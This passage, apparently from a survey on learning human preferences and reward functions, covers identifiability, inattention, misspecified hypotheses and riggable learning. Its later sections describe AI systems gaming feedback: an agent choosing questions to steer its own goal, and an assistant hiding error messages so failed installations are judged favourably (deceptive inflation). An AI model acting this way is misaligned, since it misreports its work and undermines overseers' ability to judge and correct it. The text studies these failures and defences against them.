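| To perform each of these movements for its own sake | By always choosing the most rewarding next movement |

More observations don't help, because the argument already assumes that the learner can predict the person's behaviour perfectly in every situation. Questions don't help either, because an answer is more behaviour to explain. In the Bradley–Terry model, for example, reversing the signs of every reward and of the rationality coefficient leaves all the probabilities unchanged. An expert who prefers A and usually picks it therefore gives the same answers as one who prefers B but usually picks A by mistake.

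Scientists often choose the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation, and find that choosing the simplest doesn't help either. The program for "soak the laptop and always fail" needs only two more minus signs than the program for "protect the laptop and succeed". The program for "wants nothing" is barely longer than a description of the behaviour itself. A realistic explanation would have to describe human biases in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The claim that realistic explanations are more complex is a plausible conjecture, but the sign-reversal argument doesn't depend on it.

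Their own reply is that people constantly judge each other's aims and mistakes, and often agree. People must therefore share assumptions that go beyond simplicity, and a designer can build some of these into the learner. Assuming that people choose what they prefer more often than not rules out the owner who wants to soak the laptop. Nearly every method in this field makes this weak assumption by using a positive rationality coefficient. Systematic errors that leave most choices correct, such as always underestimating distances on video, are harder to handle.

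*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two ways to deal with such errors. Researchers can add known biases to the model of human behaviour by hand, or have the system learn the model from data, which requires some cases where the system already knows the goal. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which connects this problem to similar work in economics, gives the example of a server who gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing. Because the reward is known, an analyst can work out the server's beliefs from their choices. The coffee robot could likewise ask its owner which of two paths passes closer to the laptop, measure the errors, and allow for them when it asks about preferences. It would have to assume that the owner makes the same errors on both kinds of question.

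Decisions with uncertain outcomes can also help. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, consider a doctor who decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack. If the tests were always conclusive, every sensible doctor would make the same decisions, so a learner couldn't tell how the doctor weighs the two kinds of mistake. When the diagnosis is uncertain, a doctor who treats everyone with at least a 20% chance of a heart attack shows that they consider missing one four times as bad as treating someone needlessly. Laidlaw and Russell prove that a learner can sometimes recover this trade-off exactly, even if the doctor ignores some of the evidence. But the learner must know what kinds of decision rule the doctor might use, so it still relies on an assumption about how people make mistakes.

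### Close or just hard to see?

One common source of error is limited attention. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models each comparison as

log-odds of choosing A = default + attention × (R(A) − R(B)),

where the default is a tendency to choose A regardless of its merits, for instance because it is longer or comes first. Attention can vary from one question to the next. If people split 50:50 with no default, the two options may be equally good, or one may be much better in a way that nobody notices. Comparisons alone can't separate reward, attention and default.

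Inattention increases the number of answers a learner needs even when the learner knows exactly how large it is. Suppose two options differ by one point and the learner wants to identify the better one with at most a 5% chance of error. Xing's lower bound on the number of answers is 4 if attention is 1 and 325 if attention is 0.1. Choosing questions well can't make up for this unless the chosen questions also make the difference easier to notice. Giving the expert more time or better information about the options might make up for it. Xing also uses data from a perceptual task to illustrate how response times and eye movements can provide information that the choices don't contain.

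### When every hypothesis is wrong

Suppose the owner cares only about motor noise, which isn't one of the robot's features. The robot has its usual two hypotheses, the person and the laptop, and asks about pairs of equally noisy paths. The owner would answer "A" with probability 0.73 under the first hypothesis and 0.27 under the second. The owner actually has no preference, so picks A half the time.

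Each answer multiplies the odds between the hypotheses by 0.73/0.27 or its inverse. This changes the log-odds by almost exactly 1, up after "A" and down after "B". Since the two answers are equally likely, the log-odds follow a random walk, which after n steps is typically √n from its starting point. After 100 answers, that distance is 10. The odds are then about 22,000 to 1, so the robot is more than 99.99% sure of a false hypothesis.

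After 100 answers, the log-odds have a 37% chance of being at least 10 away from zero, and the robot has a 76% chance of being more than 98% sure of one hypothesis or the other. More answers make the problem worse, because the typical distance from zero keeps growing.

A stopping rule wouldn't help reveal that all of the robot's hypotheses are wrong. If the robot stops as soon as it is 95% sure, it will need nine answers on average, compared with about six if one of its hypotheses were correct. An observer probably wouldn't notice the difference.

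### Checking for a missing hypothesis

The belief shows only which hypothesis fits the answers better, so the robot also needs to check whether that hypothesis fits them well. For the log-odds to reach 10 after 100 answers, the owner must have chosen A 55 times. The leading hypothesis predicts 73, with a standard deviation of 4.4, so the answers that made the robot so confident in it are four standard deviations from its prediction.

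The designer can automate this check by adding a hypothesis that predicts 50:50 for every question. If this hypothesis starts with a probability of 1%, the same 55 "A" answers raise it to about 96%. This warns the robot that something is wrong, but doesn't show whether the owner cares about something else or doesn't care at all.

Preferences with a circular component can also lead a fitted model to the wrong ranking. Xing gives an example with three options whose true values are 2, 1 and 0. People choose the best over the second 60% of the time, the best over the worst 60%, and the second over the worst 88%, because the last difference is much easier to see. The majority is right every time, yet the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model ranks the second option above the best. If every option had a single score, the log-odds of best over second and second over worst would add up to those of best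 over worst. Here they add up to 2.4, but the log-odds of best over worst are only 0.4.

Xing looked for this mismatch in 15,001 votes on 32 language models from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. The share of the variation that no set of scores could explain was 4.2%, compared with 2.5% expected from chance alone (p = 0.008). Inattention may not be the cause, because combining votes from many people and prompts can also produce circular preferences. The effect was small, about 0.001 bits per comparison after allowing for chance. The test cannot detect anything that behaves like a score, such as a consistent preference for a familiar format.

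A robot that uses active learning may never ask the question that would reveal a missing hypothesis. If the owner doesn't care about the apple under any of the robot's hypotheses, every question about the apple has an information gain of zero. If the owner does care about it, the robot will never find out. The robot has a chance to notice if it also asks some random questions and checks how well its belief predicts the answers, or if it occasionally asks an open-ended question.

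A more flexible reward function can represent more possibilities. In simulations in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a Gaussian process kept improving as it received more answers to actively chosen questions, while a weighted sum stopped improving with more than 10% of its preference predictions still wrong. But flexibility only helps with features that the robot can measure.

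Even after someone has identified a neglected feature, asking about that feature alone isn't enough. Merker and colleagues found that the robot quickly learned about the feature from such questions, but not how to balance it against the features it already knew about.

Methods that discard every candidate contradicted by an answer, such as Roy and Huang's search through formulas of limited size, may eventually have none left. Running out of candidates clearly indicates a problem, though a mistaken answer can also cause it. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) finds such methods highly vulnerable to false answers unless they are designed to tolerate them.

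### A child who asks the right parent

Questions can unintentionally influence answers. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions affects what people say about their own values. A system could also learn to exploit such effects if it is rewarded according to the goal it ends up with.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whatever goal the parent names. A child who wants to be a banker can expect a reward of 10, and one who wants to be a doctor can expect 1. The child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", so asking the mother is a way to choose the easier goal. Even if asking her loses the child 1 point whichever goal the child adopts, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than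 1. Yet under either goal, asking the father would have been better by 1 point.

A learning process is *riggable* if the agent's actions can change the reward function it learns on average. It is *uninfluenceable* if the correct reward function depends only on facts outside the agent's control, so that answers only reveal those facts. Suppose an agent learns which career is right for someone by asking one of their parents. If the parents always agreed, asking either of them would reveal the right career.

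A process can also be unriggable and still open to manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals, so that its goal is to lose whichever side it plays. "White wins" and "black wins" each still have a 50% chance of being the goal, so the average doesn't change. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap.

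Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on a small grid version of the career problem. Money is worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each step costs 0.1. The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct. The agent in the last column always uses the answer the mother would give, whether or not it asks her.

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Its own estimate | True reward | Reward with uninfluenceable learning |
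|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, though it knows her answer | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Any combination, equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the second row, the agent avoids a question because it knows the answer would leave it with the less rewarding goal. Until it asks, it gives both careers an equal probability of being right, so the money has an expected value of 5 points.

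Bayesian updating avoids these problems if the answer model is right, because no question can then push the belief in a chosen direction on average. The coffee question moves the probability of the "person" hypothesis from 0.50 to either 0.77 or 0.14, but the average, weighted by the chance of each answer, is still 0.50.

The protection fails if the way the robot asks affects the answer and the model doesn't include this effect. Suppose a flattering camera angle makes owners of both kinds choose path A 90% of the time. The average belief rises to 0.70, and the robot's own estimate of how well it will do rises from 1.25 to 1.46. The owner actually gets 0.95 on average, less than the 1.0 they would get if the robot didn't ask. A robot that picks questions by information gain has no reason to look for such an angle, but one that learns how to ask by trial and error, with its own estimate as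 the reward, could well find it.

One remedy is to define the goal by what people would have said without the agent's interference. Armstrong and colleagues compare three instructions about a goal in an envelope. An agent told to follow what somebody wrote an hour ago can't influence the goal. An agent told to follow what the envelope will contain in an hour can write the note itself. If the agent is told to follow what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched it on, writing a note is pointless. It is hard, however, to work out what people would have said and to specify in advance what counts as asking. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that any process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

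A simpler precaution is to finish asking questions before the system starts pursuing the goal, and to choose them only for the information they provide. Developers who train language models online can't take this precaution, because they keep collecting judgements of behaviour that they have already trained to score well.

### Judging only what is visible

A system can also get more favourable judgements by changing what the expert sees. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers an assistant that installs software and can add a command to hide error messages from the log a person reads. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 and not trying is worth 0. A person who sees no error message might think there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90% chance that it didn't try. They would value that run at −0.5 and, under the Bradley–Terry model,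 have a 99% chance of preferring it to a run with a visible failure. If the installation failed in both runs, this preference rewards the assistant only for hiding the failure.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The opposite problem, overjustification, is doing worse in order to look better, as when an assistant fills the log with details the person would rather not read, just to show that it did the work. Lang and colleagues prove that if a system learns from such judgements as though people saw everything, and the truly best policy doesn't look best by those judgements, then the policy that does look best must show at least one of these problems. Their proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log.

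Asking about different pairs of logs doesn't solve this, because the person never sees what is missing. The system can instead model what the person believes after reading each log. In four small simulated tests, ordinary learning never found the best policy, while learning with a correct model of the person's beliefs found it in three, one of which Lang and colleagues attribute to luck. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant used the command that hides errors, so the system can't learn separate values for the two cases from the judgements. The model of the person's beliefs also has to be roughly right, and beliefs can differ between people.

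The more direct solution is to show more of the execution. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to look for deception in everything an agent did. This reduced deception in small language models more than the strongest alternative they tested.
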